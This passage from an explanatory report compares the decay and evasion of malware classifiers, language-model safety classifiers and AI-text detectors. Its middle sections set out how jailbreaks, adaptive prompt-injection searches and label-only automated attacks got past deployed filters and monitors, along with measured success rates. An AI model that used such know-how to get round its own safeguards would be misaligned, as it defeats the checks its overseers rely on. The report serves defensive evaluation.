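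These cases partly answer the objection that real attackers don't behave like the ones in research papers, since thousands of criminals did query detectors repeatedly before an attack. As far as the records show, they changed their malware with packing tools and trial and error rather than by computing gradients.

### The Cylance bypass

Developers train a learned classifier on large numbers of malicious and harmless files, and it assigns weights to features such as the permissions a program requests or the functions it calls. Because it doesn't look for an exact pattern, it can flag malware that nobody has seen before, including repacked copies that no longer match a signature. Some vendors said this ended the race between signatures and new variants.

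Cylance, which BlackBerry had recently bought, sold an antivirus product built around such a classifier. In July 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber announced that its researchers had studied a copy installed on their own machine and found one kind of change that made the classifier rate most malicious files as safe, without a separate search for each file. The change worked on close to 90% of the 384 malicious files in their larger test.

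Cylance disputed that the bypass was universal and said it affected one component of the product in certain circumstances. Within days, the company had corrected the scoring on its own servers and said it would send an updated program to customers' machines. Until that update arrived, machines that relied on their installed copy were still exposed to a weakness that criminals could have read about in the press.

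### Four years with the same classifier

Researchers reported scores of up to 0.99 for Android malware classifiers in the 2010s. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, showed that much of this success came from how the classifiers were tested. Many studies mixed apps from all years and split them at random, so the classifiers trained on some malware newer than the malware they were tested on. Some studies used a far higher proportion of malware than a real app store contains.

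The scores in question are F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of flagged apps that really are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious apps that the classifier flags. With precision P and recall R,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

so a classifier needs both to score well. With a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.49, for example, it scores 0.62.

Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They trained classifiers on the 2014 apps and tested them on the following 24 months in chronological order. Drebin, a linear classifier, averaged an F1 score of 0.58, down from 0.91 when they shuffled the dates. MaMaDroid, which models how an app's functions call one another, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. A neural network that used Drebin's features did best in the chronological test, at 0.64.

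In *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the study, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) doubled the collection to 259,230 apps and followed Drebin and the neural network for four years without updating either.

| Year after training | Drebin, average F1 | Neural network, average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Drebin's score declined unevenly. It was between 0.74 and 0.75 in each of the first three quarters, 0.62 in the fourth, and 0.50 in the fifth. In the last quarter it fell from 0.55 to 0.14, its lowest score, which may reflect something unusual about those three months. A provider that retired Drebin after nine months would have seen almost no decline, while one that kept it for 21 months, the service life of OpenAI's old moderation model, would have seen its quarterly score fall to 0.57.

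Most of Drebin's decline in the first two years came from missed malware. In that time it missed 3,716 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 596 harmless ones. Its precision stayed stable until the third year, so customers would have had few extra false alarms to warn them that detection was getting worse.

Kan and colleagues found that classifiers for other kinds of file decayed much less. A classifier for Windows programs, trained on three months of data, averaged 0.80 over the next 21 months. One for PDF documents averaged 0.97, but its test lasted only ten weeks. The researchers suggest that Windows and the PDF format change more slowly than Android. However, the Windows collection counted a file as malware only if at least 40 antivirus products flagged it, which excludes the malware that is hardest to detect.

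A milder form of this problem affects the Android results. In both versions of *TESSERACT*, an app counted as malware if at least four antivirus products flagged it and as harmless if none did. Malware that every product missed would have been labeled harmless, and a classifier that passed it would have been scored as correct. The figures therefore describe decay only on malware that antivirus products eventually caught.

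Nor do they separate evasion from ordinary drift. Android itself changed over those years, for example, and legitimate developers adopted new functions.

### What retraining costs

Pendlebury and colleagues also tested how much labelling it takes to keep a classifier useful. Each month they labelled some or all of the new apps and retrained the classifier. When they labelled only some, they chose the apps whose classification was least certain, a method known as active learning.

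| Share of new apps labelled | Apps labelled in 24 months | Drebin, average F1 | MaMaDroid, average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Miller and colleagues estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand. At that rate, labeling 709 apps takes nine days and labeling 71,988 takes 900 days, which is longer than the two years of the test. Labeling the first 709 apps gave Drebin more than half of the possible improvement. Slowing ordinary decay therefore takes fairly little labeling, provided that someone can tell which of the uncertain apps are malicious.

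Leaving the model unchanged and withholding its least certain decisions raised Drebin's score about as much as labelling 1% of the apps, but it put 10,283 apps in quarantine for someone to inspect.

### Attacks on old and updated classifiers

The *TESSERACT* studies measured decay without simulating an attacker. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) both measured decay and simulated an attacker. They used 224,965 Google Play apps dated 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malware. They attacked seven classifiers, each trained on three different sets of features.

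The simulated attacker saw only the target classifier's labels and could test each malicious app at most 20 times. It could choose from between 1,739 and 4,804 ready-made changes, depending on the features, that leave an app's malicious behaviour intact. It also had a surrogate classifier, trained on different apps from the target's. The attacker used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, on the surrogate to learn which changes to make and when to use a test on the real target.

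Across 1,764 pairings of surrogate and target, the attack succeeded on 78.8% of the malicious apps and used an average of 7.4 tests per app. At Scan4You's price for single scans, those tests would have cost about $1.11 per app. When the surrogate and target were of the same type and used the same features, the success rate rose to 96.6% and the average fell to 3.6 tests.

A program that chose changes at random from the same set succeeded on 59.4% of apps. Most of the attacker's success therefore came from having many harmless-looking changes and 20 chances to try them, as with the language model that reworded political claims. Learning from practice raised the attacker's success rate by 19 percentage points and saved about three tests per app.

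This learning carried over well between classifiers of different ages. McFadden and colleagues trained some surrogates on apps from 2021 and the targets on apps from 2022, or the other way round, and success stayed at 96.6% if both classifiers had the same type and features. Finished evasions carried over less well. Of the apps that had evaded the surrogate, 59.4% also evaded the target without further changes in those same pairings, and 43.3% did so across all pairings. An attacker who knows how to beat one version can thus do much better against another by running a few more tests on it than by resubmitting the same apps.

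Frozen classifiers also became easier to attack as they aged. The attack succeeded on 70.0% of malicious apps from the year of the classifier's training data, and on 78.7%, 89.4% and 95.4% of those from one, two and three years later. These figures include only apps that every classifier had caught before the attacker changed them. The attack probably succeeded more often on newer malware because the classifiers recognised it less confidently, so smaller changes were enough to evade them. If so, an old version is easier to evade even for attackers who learned nothing about it while it was in service.

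McFadden and colleagues then compared ways of updating the classifiers over three years. Drift updates used active learning with 400 newly labelled apps a month. Adversarial training meant attacking the classifier before release, adding the successful evasions to its training data, and repeating this for 15 rounds. The last method added new evasions, made from that month's malware, to each monthly drift update. The table gives the average F1 score on unaltered apps and the average attack success rate.

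| Update method | F1, unaltered apps | Success, label-only attack | Success, attack trained with full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 93.9% | 99.9% |
| Drift updates | 0.50 | 88.5% | 98.2% |
| Adversarial training before release | 0.30 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training, then ordinary drift updates | 0.48 | 20.6% | 19.4% |
| Adversarial training, then drift updates with new evasions | 0.49 | 0.8% | 0.6% |

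Monthly drift updates nearly doubled the F1 score but lowered the success of the label-only attack by only about five points. Although the provider replaced its classifier every month for three years, an attacker who never changed methods still evaded it almost nine times in ten. Adversarial training stopped nearly all the attacks, but the classifier still missed so much new malware that many criminals would not have needed to disguise theirs. Ordinary drift updates then undid part of the protection, because they trained the classifier on new apps but not on the evasions. Only the last method did well on both F1 and resistance to attack.

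The success rates below 1% are too optimistic for a real deployment, because the attackers kept the methods they had learned at the start. In a separate test, attackers with unlimited access to the hardened classifiers succeeded on 9.9% of apps with *REPLICANT*'s method and 16.3% with an older one. In a further test, McFadden and colleagues hardened classifiers against half of the stock of changes. An attacker limited to that half succeeded 8.7% of the time, while an attacker with the whole stock succeeded 91.3% of the time. Adversarial training seems to teach a classifier to recognise particular tricks, so a provider has to repeat it when attackers find others.

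Hardening also lowered the average F1 score in the first month after training from 0.80 to 0.75, so customers would have had a slightly worse product at first in return for the protection.

These results come from one collection of Android apps, and the researchers calculated how each change would affect an app's features instead of building and running every altered app. The attack rates also depend on the set of changes available to the attackers, and a criminal's set might be better or worse. The comparison between update methods is more reliable than any single rate because every method faced the same attackers.

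### How far other detectors resemble antivirus software

The main difference is whether the vendor can watch attackers practise. Scan4You ran antivirus products where their vendors could not see the tests. A hosted text detector is more like Trend Micro's web-reputation service, which let the company see what criminals were about to do.

Trend Micro could recognise the few services that sent the requests and block the address in each one. A text-moderation provider may be unable to do either, because an attacker who tests sentences from an ordinary developer account looks like any other customer, and blocking one sentence doesn't stop the next rewording. A record of the tests is useful only if the provider can distinguish them from ordinary requests. Antivirus software is a much closer comparison for a detector that attackers can run on their own machines.

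A hosted provider can also repair a detector for everyone at once, as Cylance did with the scoring on its servers, but it gives up this advantage if it keeps the unrepaired version available. Antivirus vendors rarely do so. They push frequent updates to all their customers, although a faulty update can occasionally disable customers' machines. Hardly anyone uses a four-year-old antivirus classifier without updates, so *TESSERACT* measured what would happen in that case rather than what customers have experienced. Text detectors come closer to the experiment's conditions because their providers let customers pin a version for a year or two.

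When malware gets past a signature, the vendor adds another one and the rest keep working. A classifier uses a single learned rule to cover far more files, so one weakness can let hundreds of unrelated files through, and retraining to fix it may change the scores of files that have nothing to do with the attack. Learned detectors of any kind, including text detectors, are therefore harder to repair quickly than the history of signature updates suggests.

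Vendors of malware detectors also find out about many of their mistakes. Malicious programs steal money or lock files, victims complain, analysts take the program apart, and after about a year the industry mostly agrees on what it was. This process allowed researchers to label the apps in *TESSERACT* and is why 709 labels could improve a detector so much. When a machine-written essay passes as a student's own work, the mistake may never be discovered, and no analyst can take the essay apart to find out who wrote it. A provider of a detector for machine-written text may therefore be unable to collect the kind of labels that made retraining easy for malware, or even to measure how far its frozen version has declined.

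## Safety classifiers for language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but some prompts, called jailbreaks, get a model to answer them anyway. Many developers therefore add safety classifiers, separate detectors that read requests and answers and can stop an answer before the user has seen all of it. Their mistakes are easier to identify than those of detectors for machine-written essays, because the provider handles both the request and the answer, and an expert can read the answer and judge whether it would help someone build a weapon.

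### Input, output and exchange classifiers

An input classifier reads the request before the model answers. An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and cuts it off if the score reaches the threshold. Anthropic's earlier safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons used one of each. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that this left a gap because the output classifier read the answer without the request, and some answers look harmless on their own. Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request.

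Running a second language model over every conversation takes a lot of compute, so Anthropic added a first stage that needs less. This stage is a linear probe, a linear detector that reads the numbers the guarded model computes internally as it writes. If the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier and combines the two scores. Anthropic tried this on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 5,500 to the second stage, and the whole system flagged about 50.

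That rate is much lower than the 17.1% of acceptable comments that OpenAI's moderation model flagged in the audit by Hartmann and colleagues. Few ordinary conversations involve topics close to weapons of mass destruction, whereas many acceptable comments use the same words as toxic ones.

Lowd and Meek's result on linear detectors does not apply to the probe because their attacker could set each feature directly. An attacker facing the probe can only write text, from which the model computes the features.

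A provider can replace an external classifier for every model at once, including models that customers have pinned. A probe reads the internal activations of one model, so each model still in service needs its own. Keeping an old language model available therefore doesn't require freezing all its detectors, but it does mean maintaining more probes.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a frozen jailbreak detector gets worse. The researchers assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign requests, all dated between February and December 2023. The benign requests came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers checked these by hand.

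The other 3,000 came from JailbreakChat, a public website where users voted on jailbreaks. The researchers drew ten for each day. Half the time they favoured jailbreaks with many votes, to imitate novices, and half the time those gaining votes quickly, to imitate people who follow the latest techniques. They paired nearly every jailbreak with a different harmful request so that a detector could not succeed by memorising the requests.

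They then trained a detector, based on a small language model, on the first month of data and froze it. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of benign requests, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months.

This increase measures drift rather than evasion. Piet and colleagues assume that the attacker either doesn't know about the detector or doesn't design jailbreaks to get past it. Nobody could have designed the test jailbreaks to evade it, because the researchers built the detector after those jailbreaks were written. The people who wrote them were trying to beat chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose developers kept training the chatbots to resist known jailbreaks.

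The sampling also affects how fast the jailbreaks seem to change. The 3,000 prompts from JailbreakChat contain only 76 distinct jailbreaks, each combined with many different requests, so much of the drift is a change in which jailbreaks are popular. A deployed detector might have faced more variety.

Piet and colleagues found an easy way to correct this drift. Each week, they used the current detector to label the new prompts, then retrained it on all the data so far as if those labels were correct. Over the whole period, this self-training reduced the miss rate from 4.2% to 0.3%, again with false alarms on 0.1% of benign requests. Retraining each week on correct labels did no better. In the last month, retraining monthly worked as well as retraining weekly.

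Self-training worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. If a new jailbreak still resembles an old one, the detector labels it correctly and learns its new features in time for the next change. Self-training worked much less well when the researchers trained the first detector on one week of data instead of a month. The table shows miss rates for that case, with false alarms on 0.3% of benign requests.

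| Retraining | Every week | Every month | Every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the detector's own labels | 2.7% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| With correct labels | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

A detector that was never retrained missed 4.5%, so self-training every two months achieved nothing.

An adaptive attacker would cause a worse problem, because self-training would add each successful evasion to the examples of harmless text. The detector would then learn to pass more prompts like it.

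In a further test, the self-trained detector coped poorly with unfamiliar jailbreaks. The researchers generated prompts with GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks that were not in the training data. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, the detector caught 14% of those made with GCG and 10% of those made with AutoDAN. These attacks only looked different from what people had been writing in 2023, and they were not aimed at the detector either.

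Piet and colleagues also built a monitor that identifies jailbreaks by their effect. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, the monitor checks whether the same wording also gets answers to other harmful requests. It caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts. On the 2023 jailbreaks, it was less accurate than the self-trained detector, missing 4.1% of the successful ones with false alarms on 1% of benign requests. But it can supply labels that don't depend on the detector's output, much as malware analysts can label a suspicious program by running it to see what it does.

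### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the main source of evidence on attackers who adapt. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose 12 published or commercial defences and tried to break each one. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model will read, such as an email, to make it do something its user didn't ask for. For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work from four kinds: gradients, reinforcement learning, an automated search that kept and varied the most promising attempts, and a contest with more than 500 human participants.

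Four of the 12 defences were filters, meaning separate detectors placed before or after the model. The researchers tested them on prompt injections, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the guarded model.

| Filter | Success rate of the automated search |
|---|---|
| Protect AI Detector | over 90% |
| PromptGuard | over 90% |
| Model Armor | over 90% |
| PIGuard | 71% |

The contestants also beat the filters, with 123 successful injections even in the strictest setting.

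Many of the successful injections looked like routine office messages. To catch more of them, a filter would have to flag more ordinary messages, and these filters already raised more false alarms than the other defences. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, as one layer among several.

The other eight defences did no better overall. Three of them add instructions or markers to the prompt to keep the model on its task, and attacks on these succeeded at least 95% of the time. Three train the model on examples of attacks, and attacks on these succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. The last two rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The researchers bypassed one of these every time. They bypassed the other 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time once they knew.

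These figures show that a determined attacker can find working attacks, but not how long it takes. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. Their search also had access to the filters' confidence scores, which a provider can hide. Three of the four filters were fairly small models, and larger classifiers such as Anthropic's may be much harder to beat.

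Both studies tested Meta's PromptGuard. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, it missed 13.1% of jailbreaks when set to flag 1% of benign requests. In the other study, the adaptive search evaded it over 90% of the time. The studies used different tasks and perhaps different releases of PromptGuard, so the large gap is only a rough measure of the effect of adaptation.

### Why fixed attack sets overstate robustness

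Researchers often test a defence on attacks that others have already published. A low success rate on these attacks can be falsely reassuring, because it is an average over attempts that weren't designed to beat this defence, and an attacker needs only one attempt that works.

Suppose a detector misses 2% of the attacks in a fixed set. If an attacker makes n different attempts and each has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is

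1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is 51% for 35 attempts and 87% for 100. Real attempts aren't independent, since a detector that recognises one trick will catch most variations on it. But a real attacker also doesn't choose attempts at random, and can use each result to improve the next.

MetaSecAlign is one of the model-training defences. Its developers reported that fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks for AI agents. When Nasr and colleagues replaced the fixed attacks with their search on the same tasks, attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

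Developers know published attacks best and use them to design and train their defences, so testing on similar attacks partly measures memorisation. Many of these attacks also entered the collections because they worked on earlier models, so developers have had time to fix the weaknesses that the attacks exploit.

Fixed test sets are useful for finding bad defences, because a detector that fails against well-known attacks will also fail against new ones. They also allow fair comparisons over time, which is why Piet and colleagues needed one to measure drift. But their 0.3% miss rate for weekly self-training was also measured on a fixed set, so it gives no reason to expect an adaptive attacker to fail 99.7% of the time.

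### Discovery rates for Anthropic's classifiers

A provider can measure how often attackers succeed by paying people to attack a detector and counting their attempts and successes. Anthropic has done this for successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains on data generated from a set of written rules called a constitution. The maximum reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign.

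Each participant tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The last column of the table adds 95% Poisson intervals for their counts, calculated on the assumption that discoveries occur independently and at a constant rate per query.

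| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Probe and external classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The newest system had the lowest rate, and Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the most robust they tested, but a single vulnerability is too little evidence to rank it. The interval for its rate runs from almost zero to well above the oldest system's measured rate. If the two systems were equally robust, the newest would have at most one vulnerability about 15% of the time by chance alone.

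There is better evidence that the exchange classifiers as a group improved on the original pair. Participants found 8 vulnerabilities in the three later systems across 993,000 queries. If nothing had improved, a result at least this favourable would occur about 4% of the time. The campaigns weren't identical, because Anthropic changed the rewards and half the questions during the programme. It also gave participants sample questions and grading criteria for the last two systems, which should have made their task easier.

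To show with 95% confidence that attackers would find fewer than one vulnerability per million queries on average, a provider would need to test a classifier with about three million queries and find none. That is 15 times as many queries as the newest system received. Based on the testing so far, if attackers send that system a million queries while it is in service, its provider can expect between 0.1 and 28 discoveries.

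Even these intervals are probably too narrow. Discoveries tend to come in clusters, because someone who finds one weakness can often find a similar one. The rate of discovery also depends on who is attacking. No participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

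Hours of work are easier than queries to compare with a version's service life. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system. Ten people working 40 hours a week would reach that total in a little over four weeks, while OpenAI's old moderation model was in service for 92 weeks. The person who found the one vulnerability reported spending 30 hours on it, but that figure excludes the time spent by everyone who tried and failed. When their time is included, the average is one discovery per 1,736 hours, with a 95% interval from about 310 to 69,000 hours.

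Some models now take much longer to break. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The institute's testers broke the older one in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed over seven hours to break the newer one. They had still broken every model they had tried. Davies attributed the improvement mainly to developers' investment in safeguards, such as separate classifiers, rather than to the models becoming more intelligent.

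### Automated attacks on deployed classifiers

In February 2026, according to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an automated attack succeeded against classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI while seeing only whether each query was flagged. It took 660,000 to 800,000 queries, which cost $210 to $330, on accounts exempt from bans.

Anthropic has since automated its own search for weaknesses. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of building a system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bounty programme combined. In October it announced that it had reached this goal, after comparing the system with bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

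Automated attack discovery now lets Anthropic find more weaknesses before releasing a classifier, but attackers may build similar systems. An outsider's version would probably be less effective, since Anthropic knows how its classifiers work and can test them without being banned. Even so, a provider that estimates how long a frozen version will last from how quickly people find weaknesses is likely to be too optimistic.

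### Differences between developers

In June and July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, compared the safeguards of four companies (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They combined 67 jailbreaking techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500.

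The team tried the attacks on requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one of five categories. They estimated what it would cost an attacker with FAR.AI's tools to find one by random search. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results, gives the lower limit on this cost for the two models that nobody broke.

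| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely too low than too high. When people checked a sample of the results, they found that the automated grader had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes.

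The zeros are weaker evidence. Timm and colleagues tested a fixed set of attacks and excluded every method that adjusts an attack in response to the target's answers, mainly because of the expense. Zero successes in 1,000 random attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.3%. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so about 300,000 of them could still work. FAR.AI had also tested earlier versions of Anthropic's classifiers, so Anthropic may have already fixed the weaknesses that FAR.AI's testers tend to look for. FAR.AI describes a pass as a minimum standard, not proof of security.

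The comparison between companies is more reliable, because every model faced the same attacks. It also matters when deciding whether to retire an old version, because an attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok. Withdrawing an old Claude model therefore protects the public only from attackers who have no easier alternative.

Timm and colleagues also tested older models from three of the companies. They found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so their test could not distinguish these models from their successors. The expert attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four categories the newer model had about as many as the older one, or more. A newer version can therefore be safer in one area without being safer in others.

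The strongest safeguards cover only some kinds of harm. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used automated attacks to pursue 7,826 harmful aims in ten categories. A jailbreak counted only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, confirmed it. The most successful attack succeeded for 5.0% of the aims with Claude Fable 5 and 8.5% with Claude Opus 4.8, two models on which FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreaks. It succeeded for 8.8% with the newer Fable 5.1, but the researchers had switched attacking models, so they could not tell whether Fable 5.1 was easier to jailbreak.

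These results are compatible with FAR.AI's. A jailbreak that works for one request is much easier to find than one that works for most requests in a category, and many of the 7,826 aims probably fell outside the areas that Anthropic's weapons classifiers cover. Davies described a model that took his team about five hours to break for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harms.

The studies' counts are not directly comparable because each study defines success differently. Cunningham and colleagues required answers to six of eight questions, Timm and colleagues to 75% of 72 requests, and the study of Fable and Opus to only one. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a common rating scale. It grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works, and how easy it is to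 use.

A shared scale could also help settle disputes about how urgently a developer should fix a jailbreak. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers listen to outside researchers' reports but dispute how serious the findings are, set their own timetables for updating safeguards, and don't promise to act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which sends developers such reports. If a developer delays, a known jailbreak can keep working even though the developer is free to update the classifier at any time.

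### When the model checks its own conversations

Anthropic's newest detector is the language model itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes how Claude gives a short safety assessment of each conversation after responding, including a priority score for human review. The assessment takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

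On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of those it labeled high priority, with a false positive rate of 1%. That rate is 20 times the share of traffic that the probe and external classifier flagged, so self-assessment is better suited to choosing conversations for review than to blocking answers. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, so it doesn't account for misuse that both missed.

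Anthropic has used self-assessment since June 2026, and Zhang and colleagues say it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. They don't say how long the misuse had gone on, but the finding shows that attackers can get past a provider's existing detectors on a large scale without the provider noticing.

Zhang and colleagues also see an advantage in the assessments improving with each new model. But if a provider keeps old models in service, a customer who pins one also keeps its weaker self-assessment. The provider could have a newer model check the old one's conversations, but that would lose most of the savings.

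## Detectors of AI-generated text and media

Nobody can read an essay and be sure whether a person or a language model wrote it, so schools and publishers use detectors. Detectors go out of date for two reasons that are easy to confuse: people rewrite AI text to evade them, and companies release new language models that write differently.

### Classifiers and watermarks

Most detectors of AI-written text are classifiers trained on samples of human and AI writing. Others measure perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts the words of a text, and need no such samples. AI text tends to have low perplexity because models mostly generate likely words. Both kinds work without help from the company whose model wrote the text. Anyone with access to such a detector can paste in a draft, see the result and try again, although a student may not know which detector the school uses.

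A watermark detector looks for a hidden signal that the generator added. In one common scheme, the generator uses a secret key to label about half of the possible next words green, then picks green words more often than it otherwise would. The detector uses the same key to count the green words. In 200 words of human text, about 100 will be green by chance. A count of 130 or more would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 texts, so it is strong evidence of a watermark. If someone replaces two thirds of the words in a text with 130 green words, without regard to colour, the expected count drops to 110, which human text reaches about 9% of the time.

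*DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) measured how paraphrasing affects detection of SynthID, Google's text watermark. When set to flag 5% of unmarked texts, the detector caught 87.6% of watermarked texts that were 200 tokens long, or roughly 150 words. After a paraphrasing program called DIPPER rewrote the texts, the detector caught 5.4%, hardly more than it flagged by mistake. DIPPER never queried the detector, so changing the detector's version more often would not have hindered it. Longer texts would probably have kept more of the watermark signal.

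An evader can test for a watermark only if someone with the key offers a detection service. But a watermark detector works only on text from generators that add its watermark, so an evader can also switch to a generator that doesn't.

### Commercial humanizers

A humanizer is an online service that rewrites AI text so that detectors will classify it as human. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested one humanizer, Undetectable AI, against two commercial detectors, Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write three new versions of each of 306 abstracts of academic articles from 2013 to 2015, before AI writing was common, and then ran those versions through the humanizer. Both detectors used a threshold of 0.5.

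| Detector | Human abstracts flagged | AI versions missed | AI versions missed after humanizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.2 | 0% | 19.4% | 98.5% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 44.2% | 96.0% |

Finding no false positives among 306 human abstracts is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 1%, but the humanizer's effect is far too large for that uncertainty to matter. Pangram flagged 64.4% of the abstracts that Gemini had only polished, so an author who used AI to improve their own prose was much more likely to be flagged than one who put a fully AI-written abstract through a humanizer.

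Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanized abstracts kept their meaning, and a rewrite that ruins the text isn't a useful way to evade detection. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, checked this for 11 commercial humanizers. They used a public leaderboard that runs the tools on 33 AI-written texts each month and publishes the outputs, along with the probability of human authorship that seven commercial detectors assign to each. In October 2026 the tools' average probabilities ranged from 0.13 to 0.96, and nine of the 11 tools reached at least 0.60. WriteHuman, which scored highest, changed or dropped a number or name in 11 of the 19 texts that contained any. Such errors should matter to a company publishing product information, though perhaps not to a student who only wants something to hand in.

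Undetectable AI had beaten both detectors almost every time in the study by Karr and colleagues, but it had the lowest score on the leaderboard, at 0.13. Detector vendors may have updated their detectors to catch it. The two tests also used different texts, detectors and perhaps settings, so the comparison can't establish that an update made the difference.

The leaderboard saves evaders much of the work of testing because it shows which humanizer currently does best. Scan4You sold malware authors a similar service in secret, but the leaderboard also lets detector vendors download the successful evasions and add them to their training data.

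### Retraining on humanized text

Masrour and colleagues at Pangram Labs, which sells Pangram, compared two versions of a detector on the same humanized essays. They trained one version without humanized text and the other with a small amount of it.

| Training data | Humanized essays caught, default threshold | Human essays flagged, default threshold | Humanized essays caught with 5% of human essays flagged |
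|---|---|---|---|
| No humanized text | 73.1% | 0.3% | 95.7% |
| Some humanized text | 97.5% | 3.4% | 98.3% |

At the default threshold, the retrained version detects much more AI-generated text, but it would also wrongly flag 34 of every 1,000 human essays, compared with 3 for the old version. When both versions flagged 5% of human essays, retraining raised the detection rate by less than three percentage points. Most of the improvement at the default threshold therefore came from flagging more text of every kind, which the company could also have achieved by lowering the old version's threshold. However, a false positive rate of 5% is too high for most schools, and retraining might help more at a lower rate.

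At a 5% false positive rate on human-written essays, GPTZero caught 60% of the humanized essays and Binoculars, a perplexity-based detector, caught 28%. Each had caught at least 94% of the same essays before they were humanized.

Masrour and colleagues also attacked the retrained detector by training a humanizer on examples that had evaded it. The detector still caught 93.2% of this humanizer's output at the default threshold. But the company's later product, Pangram 3.2, missed nearly everything that Undetectable AI had rewritten, which suggests that a single attack by a detector's own developers is a poor guide to how well commercial humanizers will perform.

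### New generators

A detector can also start missing AI text when nobody is trying to evade it. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from 2009 to 2018. None of the rewriting was meant to fool a detector. They trained their own detectors on the results and set each one to flag 1% of human abstracts.

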